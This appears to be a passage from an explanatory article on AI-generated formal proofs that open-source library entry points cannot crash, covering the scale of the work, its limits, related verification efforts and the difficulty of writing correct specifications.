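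In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published such proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is more than a person could read, but nobody needs to, because the small core of Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs, checks each step. A mistake in Claude's reasoning would make the check fail.

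The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which each feed input into a library at a particular entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these, Claude proved that the compiled test program finishes normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The work took a few weeks.

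The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V chips. Most servers use x86 chips, for which the same library is compiled into different instructions. The proofs also don't cover code that the tests don't reach. The 239 entry points average about two per library, and a large library can have dozens.

Others have been working on some of these limits. On 30 October, Leip announced a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on an x86 chip (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents at Google to prove more ambitious properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One is that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. These proofs apply to Signal's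 unmodified code, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions and assumptions that people have to trust.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing down the right property is now the difficult part. Their company sells verification services, but the photo program illustrates the point. Requiring a proof that no input can crash the program would expose the patch that checked only captions, provided the proof had to cover the photographer's name too. The patch that cuts every caption to 50 characters would still pass, because a shortened caption doesn't crash the program. To rule that patch out, someone would have to specify that valid captions must stay intact.

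Proofs of this kind could therefore make many fixes for memory errors unnecessary, including urgent fixes for errors that let a malicious file take over a computer. A project that repeated the proof for each new version would find such errors before release, and reviewers could spend their time checking whether a change does what users need. The proofs would not have prevented the flaw in Rocket.Chat that let strangers bypass the login, since a program can let in the wrong person without crashing.

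Proofs also don't remove the existing backlog. Claude had to patch some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, and a proof about the patched code doesn't protect people who run the old version.
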